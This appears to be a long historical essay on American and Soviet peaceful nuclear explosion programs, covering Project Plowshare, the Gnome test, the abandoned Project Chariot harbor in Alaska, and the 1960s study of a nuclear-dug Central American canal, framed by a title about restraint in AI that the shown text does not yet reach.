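# Why peaceful nuclear explosions were abandoned, and what that suggests about restraint in AI

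## What peaceful nuclear explosions were and how well they worked

A peaceful nuclear explosion is a nuclear explosion with a civil purpose, such as digging a canal, breaking up ore or freeing natural gas from tight rock. The United States ran a program called Project Plowshare from 1957 to 1977, and the Soviet Union ran a larger one from 1965 to 1988. Together they carried out about 150 of these explosions. A fair number worked as their engineers had hoped, but both countries stopped anyway. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban such explosions everywhere, but it is not in force.

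That makes the episode a case of restraint, which means not developing or using a technology despite being able to and having some reason to. People now argue over whether governments and companies could show similar restraint with particular AI capabilities. The nuclear precedent helps them only if they know why the explosions ended, so this section starts with how well the explosions worked.

### Fission, fusion and depth

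A nuclear explosive can get its energy from fission or fusion. Fission splits heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium into radioactive fragments such as iodine-131, strontium-90 and caesium-137. Fusion joins hydrogen atoms into helium, which is harmless. Every fusion device so far has needed a small fission bomb to ignite it, so some fission debris always remains, but the amount depends only on how much of the energy comes from fission. A 100-kiloton device that gets 95 kilotons from fusion leaves about as much fission debris as a 5-kiloton pure fission bomb (a kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT).

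In *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, Nordyke (1998) writes that hydrogen devices promised to cut both the radioactivity and the cost of a given blast about tenfold, since their fuel is fairly cheap deuterium and lithium. The saving was large enough to revive an idea that had looked hopeless. Nordyke had been an official at Livermore, the California weapons laboratory that led Plowshare.

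But fusion also causes contamination. It releases neutrons, which make the surrounding soil and the metal of the device radioactive, and it leaves tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that mixes into natural gas and water and is impractical to filter out. A good device for digging was therefore a poor one for gas wells, so Livermore developed two. Nine tests in Nevada between 1963 and 1970 were used to develop an excavation explosive with very little fission. By Nordyke's account, each such explosive would have put less fission debris into the air than a 20-ton fission blast. The device for gas wells was narrow and produced very little tritium.

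Where the radioactivity goes depends mostly on the depth of the explosion. A cratering explosion is shallow enough to throw out earth, and it releases radioactivity into the air. A contained explosion is deep enough that its radioactivity should stay underground. It vaporizes and melts the surrounding rock, opening a cavity. In most rock the roof then collapses and leaves a tall chimney of rubble, but in salt the cavity can stay open for decades. Most of the radioactive material ends up in the melted rock, which then hardens, but a few gases, including tritium, do not.

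Engineers compare shots by "scaled depth". One version divides the depth in meters by the yield in kilotons raised to the power 1/3.4, because the depth needed increases with yield, but less than proportionally. Sedan, a 104-kiloton crater shot in 1962, was 194 meters deep, giving it a scaled depth of about 49. Soviet engineers also considered a value in the high forties close to the best for digging. Gasbuggy, a 29-kiloton shot in a New Mexico gas field, was almost 1,300 meters deep, with a scaled depth near 480. Small differences between shallow shots mattered a good deal. Two Soviet crater shots in 1965, with values of 42 and 47, released about 20 percent and 3.5 percent of their radioactivity, although wet rock probably made the first release worse.

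### Where the idea came from

The Soviet government was the first to claim that it was using nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, but it did not carry one out until 1965. In November 1949, soon after the world learned of the first Soviet atomic bomb, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Vyshinsky told a United Nations committee that his country was already using atomic energy to raze mountains and irrigate deserts. TIME's *The Magic Mountain*, published that month, reports that the American delegate, John Hickerson, replied that a country able to level mountains with its devices could also level cities with them. Vyshinsky stood by the claim, and Grey River Argus' *Soviet's Atomic Explosions to Blow Up Rocks* (1949), a New Zealand newspaper report, quotes him as insisting that blasting projects were under way "with the help of atomic energy". But the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* printed a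 version in which atomic workers merely wanted to raze mountains, and according to TIME's *Fission Wishin*, a Soviet engineer in Berlin conceded that the projects were still only a wish. Hickerson's objection came up again whenever diplomats tried to write a test ban.

Physicists who considered the idea early on were skeptical. In a short 1950 article, Fred Reines of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, considered canals, mining and melting the polar icecap, and concluded that such uses were "extremely limited in scope" because of the radioactivity. He was writing before the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953.

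In December 1953 President Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations, calling on the nuclear powers to take the atom from the soldiers and "adapt it to the arts of peace". Vyshinsky and Reines had already raised the idea of non-military explosions, so Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* is wrong to credit the speech with raising it first. Eisenhower talked about medicine, farming and electricity, and no one presented a paper on peaceful explosions at the large Geneva conference on atomic energy in 1955. But the speech did make peaceful uses a respectable subject for weapons scientists to work on.

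When the Egyptian government took over the Suez Canal in 1956, Harold Brown, a young physicist at Livermore, wondered whether nuclear explosives could dig a replacement. Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024), a magazine history of the American program, describes the resulting calculation that 520 explosions would cut a channel of about 160 miles through the Negev desert in Israel. Nobody took it up as a plan, but Brown proposed a meeting on the subject, and in February 1957 scientists from the weapons laboratories gathered at Livermore to hear 24 papers on canals, harbors, oil, power and isotopes. In June the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear technology, set up Project Plowshare.

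Those papers rested on theory, because nobody had yet fired a fully contained nuclear explosion. The AEC fired the first, Rainier, on September 19, 1957. The 1.7-kiloton device exploded in a tunnel 274 meters beneath a Nevada mesa, registered on seismographs around the world, and released no radioactivity to the air. It was a weapons test and not officially part of Plowshare, but it behaved about as the scientists had predicted, and enthusiasm at Livermore soared. Some of that enthusiasm was misplaced. Rainier showed that engineers could keep a small explosion underground, but it revealed little about excavation, Plowshare's first priority, which requires breaking the surface.

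### Mixed motives, and an agency with two jobs

Many of the scientists seem to have been sincere. Distillations describes physicists who had grown uneasy about years of bomb-making and wanted something good to come of it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, officials also welcomed anything that might restore American technical prestige. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC until 1958, hoped peaceful uses would make world opinion friendlier to weapons development and testing.

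Strauss had reason to worry about public opinion. In 1954, fallout from a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll had contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. According to *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019), which draws on the AEC's official history, the agency responded in part by promoting "clean" bombs with less fallout, and the physicist Ralph Lapp mocked Strauss for inventing "humanitarian H-bombs". Clean explosives were much easier to defend as a way to dig harbors than as weapons.

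At Geneva in September 1958, the Soviet delegate Vasily Emelyanov called Plowshare a cover for continued weapons testing, and he had a point. The designs were close enough to weapons that the AEC ran the early program under secrecy rules, and Nordyke, who was sympathetic to the program, grants that learning to build better peaceful devices would have helped with building better weapons. This doesn't prove bad faith, since Livermore spent years and many tests on reducing fission, as it would have if it really meant to dig canals. The Soviet government later took up peaceful explosions too. Nordyke thinks its support for a complete test ban delayed this until the mid-1960s, when Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the Soviet weapons complex, became an enthusiastic supporter.

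In the United States, the AEC had a second difficulty because the law required it both to promote nuclear technology and to regulate it. *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) explains that AEC officials wanted private companies to carry the financial and technical risk of new ventures, while the AEC kept responsibility for radiation safety. The agency that needed a test to go ahead therefore also decided how much radiation was acceptable. As early as 1956, after the AEC declined to release a warning about the safety of a planned reactor near Detroit, Senator Clinton Anderson suggested splitting the two functions. The split came in 1975, two years after the last Plowshare explosion.

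### What the two countries tried

The American total is fairly certain. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973, using 35 devices in all because three tests fired several at once. Nordyke's figures add up to 28 tests, probably because he includes Hutch, a shot for making heavy elements that the department's table omits. Only twelve of the tests were field experiments, and the others were mostly for developing the explosives.

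Soviet totals vary more, because compilers differ on what to include. Nordyke counts 122 explosions. The Russian government's 1996 catalogue, whose totals the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces, lists 124 explosions, which used 135 devices. It separately lists 32 tests that developed charges for industrial use, and adding those gives 156. IRIS's *PNE 117 list* (2001), a seismologists' catalogue, has only 117. It seems to leave out the seven of the official 124 that took place at the Semipalatinsk weapons test site in Kazakhstan, according to the breakdown in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*. The gap between 122 and 124 has no such simple explanation. Some popular accounts give a total of 239, which none of these catalogues supports.

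The table follows Nordyke's classification of the Soviet explosions and counts only dedicated American shots.

| Use | US shots | Soviet shots | Did it work technically? | Did it reach industrial use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digging craters, canals, dams and reservoirs | 6 | 10 | Mostly; the true cratering shots released radioactivity | No, though one Soviet crater lake still watered cattle in the 1990s |
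| Freeing oil and gas | 3 (gas) | 21 (12 oil, 9 gas) | Yes, output rose; tritium got into the American gas | No in the US; probably in the Soviet Union |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 0 | 5 | Yes, in several cases | Probably, as an emergency measure |
| Making storage cavities in salt | 0 | 28 (3 for development) | Yes | Yes, in the Soviet Union |
| Sounding the deep crust with shock waves | 0 | 39 | Yes | Yes, in the Soviet Union |
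| Breaking ore | 0 | 2 | Miners worked the sites | No wider use |
| Disposing of oil-field waste | 0 | 2 | Apparently | Other industries showed no interest |
| Preventing gas bursts in coal mines | 0 | 1 | Disputed | No |
| Making heavy elements | 5 | 13 | In part; the American search for element 114 failed | No |
| Heat for electricity | 1 | 0 | It produced measurements and no power | No |

The remaining American field experiments studied the effects of explosions, and the one remaining Soviet shot tested whether a cavity could muffle the seismic signal of a blast. Nordyke says that five Soviet uses reached industrial practice and names two of them, salt cavities for gas condensate (a light liquid that comes up with natural gas) and seismic sounding. Those two account for more than half of the Soviet explosions. The uses I marked "probably" are the most likely candidates for the other three.

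The evidence behind the Soviet rows calls for some caution because Nordyke drew much of it from the ministry and institutes that had run the program. In the coal-mine case, the ministry reported fewer dangerous bursts, but the mine's director told the press that the explosion had achieved essentially nothing. The gas industry's repeated use of the technique is better evidence that it worked. The industry sponsored 25 storage cavities and was still using many of them in the late 1990s. No American explosion produced anything that went into industrial service.

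### Gnome

Plowshare's first test, Gnome, satisfied its engineers but still went badly. The AEC invited observers from every country in the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused, but more than 400 people, including guests from 13 nations, came to the site near Carlsbad, New Mexico, on December 10, 1961. The device, of about 3 kilotons, was buried 361 meters down in a bed of salt. The scientists wanted to learn whether they could use the heat of the explosion to make electricity and recover useful isotopes from the melted salt. They also planned to run neutron experiments and measure seismic waves.

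The ground rose almost two meters and the blast opened a cavity of 27,200 cubic meters. The tunnel to the device ended in a hook so that the explosion would seal it shut. But the planners had not accounted for the water in the salt, which flashed to steam and helped the blast break through. Within minutes, radioactive vapor was pouring out of the shaft in front of the audience. Officials closed the exit road and washed down the cars. The AEC, which had run the test, announced that exposures were higher than expected but acceptable.

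Nordyke calls Gnome a technical success and a public relations disaster. "Technical success" is a little generous, because the design called for keeping the radioactivity underground and some of it escaped. But the test did produce real measurements, and the cavity held.

The Department of Energy later used a similar phrase about the gas experiments, judging their technology "technically feasible". This means only that the explosion broke the rock and gas came up the well. It doesn't establish that anyone needed the gas, could produce it at a profit, or would agree to burn it at home. Of Plowshare as a whole, the department says that planners were fairly confident about safety and less confident about beating ordinary methods on cost, and that what they lacked most was support from the public and Congress. That may be right overall but wrong for a particular harbor, canal or gas well. Lack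 of such support also can't fully explain why these programs ended, since the Soviet program ended too and didn't depend on Congress. Each project therefore has to be examined separately to find out whether it lacked a use for the result, a reasonable price, or the consent of the people who would have to live with it.

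## Project Chariot: the Alaskan harbor that was never blasted, 1958 to 1962

Plowshare's planners chose a harbor on the northwest coast of Alaska as their first big job, and they wanted to dig it with hydrogen bombs. The AEC announced Project Chariot in June 1958, scaled it down twice, and shelved it in August 1962 without detonating any bombs there. Why it was shelved is still disputed, and the AEC gave a different reason from the one its successor agency gives today.

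The harbor was mainly practice for a sea-level canal that Plowshare's scientists hoped to cut across Central America. They needed to show on American soil that they could dig on that scale. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Plowshare Program Fact Sheet Project Chariot* (1962), the site had to be in the United States, be safe for people and wildlife, meet the experiment's geological and engineering needs, and have some "possible long-term utilitarian value". Livermore picked the mouth of Ogotoruk Creek, near Cape Thompson, about 200 kilometers north of the Arctic Circle.

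| Plan | Devices, fired together | Total yield | What the AEC wanted from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Two of 1,000 kilotons, two of 200 | 2,400 kilotons | A harbor big enough for commercial shipping |
| Spring 1959 | Two of 200 kilotons, three of 20 | 460 kilotons | An excavation experiment, probably without commercial use |
| November 1960 | One of 200 kilotons, four of 20 | 280 kilotons | The same, plus a test of firing charges in a row |

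These are the AEC's figures, and other accounts divide up the first 2,400 kilotons differently. The AEC said it made the first reduction to save money and simplify the safety work. Dan O'Neill, an Alaskan researcher whose *The Firecracker Boys* (1994) is the standard history of the project, attributes the reduction to Neptune, a small underground shot whose result in October 1958 had surprised the designers. I rely on David Norton's review of the book for O'Neill's account. The last design would have left a round basin about 550 meters across and a channel about 580 meters long. The AEC expected about 3 percent of the radioactivity to escape.

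### A harbor without a customer

Edward Teller, the physicist most responsible for the hydrogen bomb and then Livermore's director, promoted the plan to Alaskans in person. According to HistoryNet, he told them that Plowshare could "dig a harbor in the shape of a polar bear". In June 1959 an Anchorage newspaper quoted him telling anyone whose mountain was in the wrong place to "just drop us a card". He also gave that year's commencement address at the University of Alaska. Many of the new state's leaders liked the idea, and a Fairbanks newspaper called a huge nuclear blast "a fitting overture to the new era".

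The harbor was supposed to export minerals, above all coal. HistoryNet cites a forecast of $176 million in exports a year within 25 years. But sea ice closes that coast for about nine months of the year, and the coal Teller had in mind lay on the far side of the Brooks Range mountains. Getting it to the water would have taken a railroad that nobody could afford to build. Another review of *The Firecracker Boys* adds that the plan depended on private investors, who never appeared. Teller told George Rogers, an economist in Juneau, "We are not interested in preserving the Eskimo as a hunter." He wanted to offer the hunters work as coal miners instead.

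The AEC's surveys in the summer of 1958 raised "substantial doubt" that anyone could mine the area's minerals at a profit, even with a harbor. By the next spring, the AEC had decided to continue Chariot purely as an experiment. Teller seems to have been slower to give up the original plan. According to Distillations, his 1960 article in *Popular Mechanics* still presented the 2,400-kiloton version.

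### Point Hope

Three villages lay within 100 miles of Cape Thompson. The Inupiat village of Point Hope, with 324 people in the 1960 census, was about 30 miles up the coast. Kivalina, with 142, was somewhat farther away in the other direction, and Noatak had 275. The people of Point Hope lived largely by hunting, and some of their caribou came from the land that the AEC wanted.

The AEC discussed the project with Alaska's governor and its delegate in Congress in 1958. No such discussion with the villages appears in its fact sheet, and Pell writes that the AEC repeatedly failed to engage with Point Hope's residents. The AEC also asked the Interior Department to set aside land around the site. The official notice of September 1958 gave the area as about 40 square miles. The correct figure was about 1,600, and the government did not correct the error until the following April.

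The villagers knew what fallout from the 1954 Bikini test had done to Pacific islanders. They formed a village council and wrote letters about the radiation and the AEC's right to the land. AEC officials held a public meeting in the village in March 1960, 21 months after announcing the project. Kitty Kinneeveauk told them she was pretty sure "you don't like to see your homeland blasted by some other people".

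Their objection therefore concerned land and consent as much as radiation, and it outlasted Chariot. Howard Rock of Point Hope later founded the *Tundra Times*, Alaska's first Native newspaper, with the journalist Tom Snapp. Norton calls the project the seedbed of the Alaska Federation of Natives, which formed later in the decade, and of the 1971 law that settled Native land claims. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that some Inupiat still described Chariot as the event that first united them as a political force.

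### From lichen to caribou to people

Biologists at the University of Alaska objected that the AEC had no plan to study the site's ecology. In January 1959 two critics, Al Johnson and Tom English, accused AEC representatives of "mendacity" to their faces. The next month the agency appointed a committee on environmental studies under John Wolfe, an ecologist on its staff, and fieldwork began in May. The AEC maintained that safety had been a primary concern from the start, but the timing suggests the criticism helped bring about the studies.

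The most important finding was that plants and animals around Cape Thompson already contained elevated levels of radioactivity from nuclear tests elsewhere in the world, even though no one had set off a nuclear explosion nearby.

A family that lives on caribou takes in far more radioactivity than the amount falling on its own village would suggest, because caribou eat a lot of lichen, especially in winter. Most plants feed through their roots and shed their leaves, so rain and soil dilute much of the fallout that lands on them. Lichens have no roots and live on what the air and rain bring. They grow very slowly and can survive for decades, so they hold the fallout of several years at once. Caribou also graze over great stretches of tundra, so each animal gathers fallout from a wide area. Caesium-137 behaves in the body much like potassium and goes into muscle, the part that people mostly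 eat. Strontium-90 behaves like calcium and goes into bone.

Averages hide this. An estimate based on fallout per square kilometer leaves out the years of storage in the lichen and the wide area over which the caribou feed, and one based on the ordinary American diet leaves out the caribou altogether. Averaging over people makes the error worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 741 people in the three villages each received a dose of 100 units and the rest of Alaska's 226,000 people each received 1. The average dose would be about 1.3 units, which would look harmless but would understate the villagers' dose by a factor of about 75.

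The studies established the route, but they could not show how much fallout Chariot itself would add. A rough estimate is possible because Pell reports that the smaller designs used fission explosives. If they were purely fission devices and 3 percent of the debris from 280 kilotons escaped, the shot would have put about as much fission debris on the surface and in the air as an 8-kiloton bomb. The AEC nevertheless wrote in August 1962 that its investigations had found no way that Chariot would endanger local people or the animals they lived on. Its Plowshare advisers also thought the shot could be safe, but they relied partly on comparisons with radioactivity at the Nevada test site, where people did not depend on caribou for food. The AEC's fallout forecasts were also not very reliable. The Sedan crater shot in Nevada that July produced five times the fallout the AEC had predicted.

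The program was large for its time, and the AEC published the results in 1966 as a volume of 42 studies and about 1,200 pages. Norton calls it the de facto prototype of the environmental impact statement, which federal law began to require in 1970. The resemblance is limited because the AEC commissioned the studies for a project it was promoting and controlled much of what was released and when.

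### What dissent cost

That control led to a fight with the scientists. Wolfe had promised those working through the University of Alaska that they could publish freely. He then held back the results of their entire second field season while publishing his committee's own opinions in early 1961. The botanist Leslie Viereck, the zoologist William Pruitt and the geographer Don Foote concluded that the AEC or the university was distorting their findings.

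Viereck resigned from the research at the end of 1960. He badly wanted to teach at the university, but felt he could not continue with the contract and keep his credibility as a scientist. A colleague, Brina Kessel, interceded for him with the university's president, William Wood, without success. Pruitt and Foote stayed on for some months, but Wood expected contract researchers to be loyal to the institution, and the university did not keep them either. About 33 years later, Viereck and Pruitt received honors that Norton describes as vindication.

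By then their work had reached other people. In the spring of 1961 the Alaska Conservation Society mailed 1,000 mimeographed copies of a bulletin about Chariot, and churches spread the story to the rest of the country. Barry Commoner, a St. Louis biologist who became one of the founders of the environmental movement, said his own involvement began when he learned about the lichen and the caribou, partly through Pruitt's work.

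### Why the AEC gave up

On August 24, 1962, the AEC announced that it would "defer, for the present" any decision on whether to recommend the explosion to the President. It said this was because some of the data it wanted was now available or could come from other experiments, and it did not mention opposition to the project. The AEC never formally canceled the project, but according to O'Neill, it had already secretly decided to abandon the explosion.

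The government now gives a different account. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site*, the AEC canceled the work "because of strong public opposition". Each account suits the agency that gave it. In 1962 the AEC wanted to promote other projects and had good reason not to tell opponents that they had won, whereas the department now looks after the site and has to get along with the people who live near it. The sequence of events is better evidence of why the project ended than either account.

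The lack of a customer can't have ended the project on its own, because the AEC knew by the spring of 1959 that the harbor probably had no commercial use and kept going for three more years. The pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union observed from late 1958 can't have ended it on its own either. The pause stopped the AEC from firing anything for almost three years, and in March 1960 the agency set a new target of spring 1962. Testing resumed in September 1961 and the AEC fired Gnome that December, but it did not carry out Chariot the following spring. The pause did give the biologists three summers of fieldwork and the villagers time to organize. Without it, the AEC might well have fired before anyone had traced the food chain.

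The AEC's stated reason is stronger than its critics might expect, because Sedan was a close substitute for Chariot as a test of how a single large charge digs a crater. Chariot's 200-kiloton device was to be buried about 244 meters down, a scaled depth of about 51 by the formula in the previous section. Sedan, fired seven weeks before the announcement, had a scaled depth of about 49 and roughly half the yield. But it was a poor substitute for the rest of the plan, since it could not show how a row of nuclear charges behaves, which the AEC first tested in 1968, or what fallout does in the Arctic.

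Gerald Johnson, who directed Plowshare, described Sedan as "an alternative to Chariot" that grew out of frustration at recommendations to cancel the Alaskan shot. If that is right, the trouble in Alaska helped move the experiment to Nevada, and its data then gave the AEC a respectable reason not to blast in Alaska.

I think the AEC left Alaska mainly because of the opposition, but leaving was easy because no company needed the harbor. By 1959 the only customers left were physicists who wanted to measure a crater, and they could do that in Nevada. If a mining company had been waiting for the port and money had been committed, the same letters and studies might only have delayed the blast or made it smaller. The AEC also gave up very little, since it went on planning to dig with nuclear explosives elsewhere.

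The two main historians differ in emphasis. O'Neill spent seven years on this one case, and his account centers on the villagers and the dissenting biologists. Norton concludes from it that dissent in a free society prevented a piece of nuclear folly. Kaufman's *Project Plowshare* (2012) covers the whole program, using archives in three countries, and describes science, politics and environmentalism as converging. Its chapter titles for these years refer to a program "on hold" and to the passage from the moratorium to the test ban, so diplomacy has a larger place in his account. O'Neill's account better explains why the AEC dropped this site, and Kaufman's better explains why Plowshare continued without it.

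Chariot left some radioactivity behind. In August 1962, after the secret decision to cancel the blast, scientists brought soil contaminated by a Nevada explosion to Ogotoruk Creek to study how water would move fallout across the tundra, then buried the soil there. O'Neill found the records in 1992. The amount was small, but nobody had told Point Hope, where people already feared that radiation was causing cancers. The government removed the soil in 1993. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *LM Meets with Native Village of Point Hope, Alaska* (2014), officials went back in March 2014 to consult the tribal council before cleaning up five old test holes.

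## The plan for a nuclear-dug canal across Central America, 1962 to 1970

The AEC could easily give up its Alaskan harbor because it wanted a canal in Central America more. The Panama Canal lifts ships over the isthmus through locks, which limit the size of the ships and which a single bomb could disable. A sea-level canal would need no locks, but it would have to cut through the Continental Divide, the ridge between the Atlantic and Pacific slopes. Coulombe (2019), in *Searching for Stability*, writes that in 1960 engineers recommended making the cut in Panama with more than 200 nuclear explosions. A presidential commission then studied the idea for five years, and in December 1970 it recommended conventional digging instead.

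### Designing a crater

A charge at the right depth throws most of the broken rock over the rim of the hole. According to Time's *Nuclear Energy*, a 1960s report on the canal plans, a charge too near the surface wastes its energy on the air and releases more radioactivity, while one too deep lifts rock that falls back into the hole, trapping more of the radioactivity but leaving little of a ditch.

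Engineers chose the depth for a given yield using scaled depth, which is the depth in meters divided by the yield in kilotons to the power 1/3.4. If a blast only had to break rock, the energy needed would grow with the volume of the crater, so the crater's width and depth would grow as the cube root of the yield. If the blast only had to lift rock against gravity, the energy would grow with volume times height, so width and depth would grow as the fourth root. The exponent is between 1/3 and 1/4 because real craters fall between these two cases.

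Sedan's scaled depth of 49 is its depth of 193.6 meters divided by 104^(1/3.4) (about 3.92). Time gives 600 feet as the best depth for 100 kilotons and 1,300 feet for a megaton, which are scaled depths of about 47 and 52.

Engineers could also use the rule to predict crater size. In the same rock and at the same scaled depth, a crater should keep its shape while its width grows in proportion to the divisor. Ten times the yield therefore makes a crater about twice as wide and twice as deep, with between seven and eight times the volume. The canal designs called for megatons because a bigger nuclear explosive costs only a little more than a small one, so the cost of moving a ton of rock falls steeply as the yield rises.

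### What the test craters showed

The AEC's six cratering shots appear below. The yields and depths are from Nordyke, and the scaled depths follow from the formula.

| Test | Date | Yield (kilotons) | Depth (m) | Scaled depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | July 1962 | 104 | 193.6 | 49 | Crater about 400 m wide, heavy fallout |
| Sulky | December 1964 | 0.09 | 27.1 | 55 | A mound of rubble |
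| Palanquin | April 1965 | 4.3 | 85.7 | 56 | An unexpected crater and a high radioactive cloud |
| Cabriolet | January 1968 | 2.2 | 51.8 | 41 | Crater 110 m wide and 37 m deep |
| Buggy | March 1968 | Five of 1.1 | 41.2 | 40 | Trench 274 m long, 91 m wide and 24 m deep |
| Schooner | December 1968 | 30 | 111.3 | 41 | Crater in wet rock, radioactivity beyond the test site |

The Sedan explosion moved 12 million tons of earth, according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter of a US government report. KQED's *The Nuclear Canal* describes a Nevada crater, evidently Sedan's, as deep enough to bury a 30-story building. The explosion worked very well for digging, but roughly 30 percent of its energy came from fission, and the unexpectedly heavy fallout drifted as far as the Midwest.

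Sulky and Palanquin were deliberately buried deep to test what happens when most of the rock falls back. They had nearly the same scaled depth but behaved quite differently. Pell reports that Palanquin's debris rose about 2,500 meters, radiation exceeded the forecast, and the cloud nearly drifted into Canada. The formula could predict the size of a normal crater fairly well, but not whether a shot might burst out abnormally.

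President Johnson postponed the next test, Cabriolet, from the spring of 1966 to January 1968, partly for fear of breaking the test ban treaty. The AEC then had to schedule it between the State of the Union address and the Nevada grazing season, when fallout could have reached the milk supply. *Deep Cut* (Keiner, 2020), a history of the canal plan, reports that the wind blew away from Mexico on the day of the test and a snowstorm kept detectable debris out of Canada. Buggy followed in March. Its five charges, placed about 46 meters apart and fired together, dug one continuous trench, the closest Plowshare came to a canal. Chet Holifield, a congressman who supported the program, called it a "miniature-size canal in the Nevada desert".

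According to press reports drawing on AEC sources, the fallout from both shots stayed within a few hundred yards of the craters. Both shots were small and in hard, dry rock. Schooner was larger and in wet rock, closer to the conditions in Panama. Its radioactivity spread beyond the test site, and the government never approved another crater test.

### The cleaner explosive

The amount of fission debris that a crater shot puts into the air depends on how much fission occurs and what fraction of the products escapes. The depth of the charge controls that fraction. The excavation explosive that Livermore developed in its nine tests reduced the fission and brought the release per charge below the 20-ton level that Nordyke reports.

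If 5 percent of Sedan's fission products escaped, they would have equaled the products of a 1.5-kiloton fission bomb, or more than 75 times the new limit. If the 20-ton figure held for all 250 explosives in one version of the canal plan, the whole project would have released less fission debris than a 5-kiloton bomb, about a third the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Supporters had reason to be excited. In 1968 newspapers were already writing of a "97 percent fallout-free" device, nicknamed the Ivory Soap Bomb after a soap famous for its purity. But the 20-ton figure covers only fission products, not tritium from the fusion fuel or soil that neutrons make radioactive. Brigadier General Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the commission's technical studies, wanted nuclear digging to succeed. Yet in *Status of the Interoceanic Canal Study* (1970), he complained that crews still could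 not return quickly to a fresh crater, which they would have to do on any job that required several rounds of blasting.

### Debris across a border

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain concluded in 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. It also bans an explosion anywhere else, including underground, if it "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state that controls the site. A contained explosion could comply easily, but a cratering explosion always puts some radioactivity into the air, where wind can carry it across borders.

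The argument was over the words "to be present". Some American officials took debris to be present if any instrument could detect it. In early 1969, Glenn Seaborg sent President Nixon *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, in which he objected that instruments could now find one atom in a roomful of air. On the officials' reading, he wrote, the Soviet Union had already broken the treaty about 25 times. He proposed counting debris as present only if it exceeded the limits in international radiation guides. The United States had used the same standard for a reactor under the Antarctic Treaty, he noted, without objection from anyone, including the Soviet government. John Kelly, who ran the AEC's peaceful explosions division, also argued that the treaty's Russian text allowed a looser reading.

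Seaborg was right that a ban on single atoms is an odd rule, because it gets stricter whenever detectors improve. But the clause mentions neither a threshold nor health, and every other government that wanted to test could have used an exception written for the AEC's convenience. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency already saw Plowshare as a threat to their efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

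Seaborg thought that even his own reading of the treaty would not cover the canal, though it would probably permit a proposed harbor in Western Australia, far from any neighboring country. For the canal, he told Nixon, the United States would need an amendment "or other formal arrangement under the treaty", with the agreement of a majority of its parties, including the Soviet Union. He expected this to be slow and difficult. Radioactive debris was unlikely to stay within Panama, which is only about 80 kilometers across at the proposed site, because the plans called for firing as much as 11 megatons at a time.

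### The commission

In January 1964 riots broke out in Panama over American control of the Canal Zone, which the United States had governed under a 1903 treaty. That September Congress authorized $17.5 million for a study of where and how to build a sea-level canal, and in December President Johnson announced that he would renegotiate the treaty. Johnson took seven months to appoint the five private citizens responsible for the study. Their chairman, Robert Anderson, also led the treaty talks with Panama.

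Keiner shows from transcripts of the canal commission's meetings that the commissioners were far from neutral at the start. They spent most of their money on the two remote routes that best suited nuclear explosives. In November 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, advised them to assume that a canal was "something that is going to happen". Up to 900 people then surveyed the forests and swamps of the Darién, the region where Panama meets Colombia.

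Congress wanted an answer by June 1968 but extended the deadline twice, finally to December 1970. The table gives Groves's estimates from 1970.

| Route | Location | Method | Cost (billions of dollars) | People living in the area to be cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nicaragua and Costa Rica | Mostly nuclear | 3.5 | More than 250,000 |
| 17 | Eastern Panama | Nuclear and conventional | 2.9 | About 40,000 |
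| 23 | Panama and Colombia | Nuclear and conventional | 3.0 (rough) | No estimate |
| 25 | Northwestern Colombia | Nuclear and conventional | 1.9 | Up to 20,000 |
| 10 | Panama, west of the Canal Zone | Conventional | 2.7 | None for radiation |
| 14 | Panama, along the present canal | Conventional | 2.8 | None for radiation |

Pell writes that up to 30,000 people might have had to leave, a number between Groves's figures for the two leading nuclear routes. In Groves, 30,000 is instead the number of people in tall buildings in Managua and San José who would have had to go outdoors on days when charges were fired on Route 8, in case the ground shock brought the buildings down. People near that route would have had to stay away throughout the blasting and for about a year afterward. Groves thought this politically impossible. Nuclear safety accounted for almost half of the route's budget.

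Route 25 would have needed 150 explosives with a total yield of 120 megatons, and it was expected to cost about $800 million less than the cheapest conventional canal. Nuclear explosives accounted for only part of the saving, because about 130 of the route's 160 kilometers ran through the low, wet estuary of the Atrato River, where dredging was cheap. The explosives were for a 32-kilometer cut through the Divide.

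Groves still would not recommend it. He said he had no "valid basis" for comparing an unproven method with one that contractors used every day. The largest single charge in the Panama design was 3 megatons, almost 30 times as powerful as Sedan. By the scaling rule, it would go about 520 meters down and leave a crater more than a kilometer wide. Nobody had fired a crater shot near that size, fired a high-yield row in uneven ground, or joined one row of nuclear craters smoothly to the next.

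### Clay shale

The engineers made their worst discovery on Route 17, which planners in 1964 had thought was the only route that could cost less than a billion dollars. Drilling showed that about 32 kilometers of the route, close to half, crossed a valley of wet clay shale, the same kind of rock that had caused the great landslides during construction of the original canal. Planners had assumed that the Darién was mostly hard basalt.

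Nuclear craters have steep sides. Coulombe gives slopes of up to 45 degrees for Danny Boy, a 1962 military crater shot of less than half a kiloton. Such slopes will stand in dry Nevada rock, but Groves expected that wet shale might need slopes as gentle as 1 in 14, or about 4 degrees. At that angle, a bank 50 meters high extends back 700 meters on each side of the channel. Groves thought the best arrangement of nuclear charges might achieve 1 in 8, but nobody had demonstrated even that. So the engineers planned to dig the valley with conventional excavation, at a cost of $1.8 billion.

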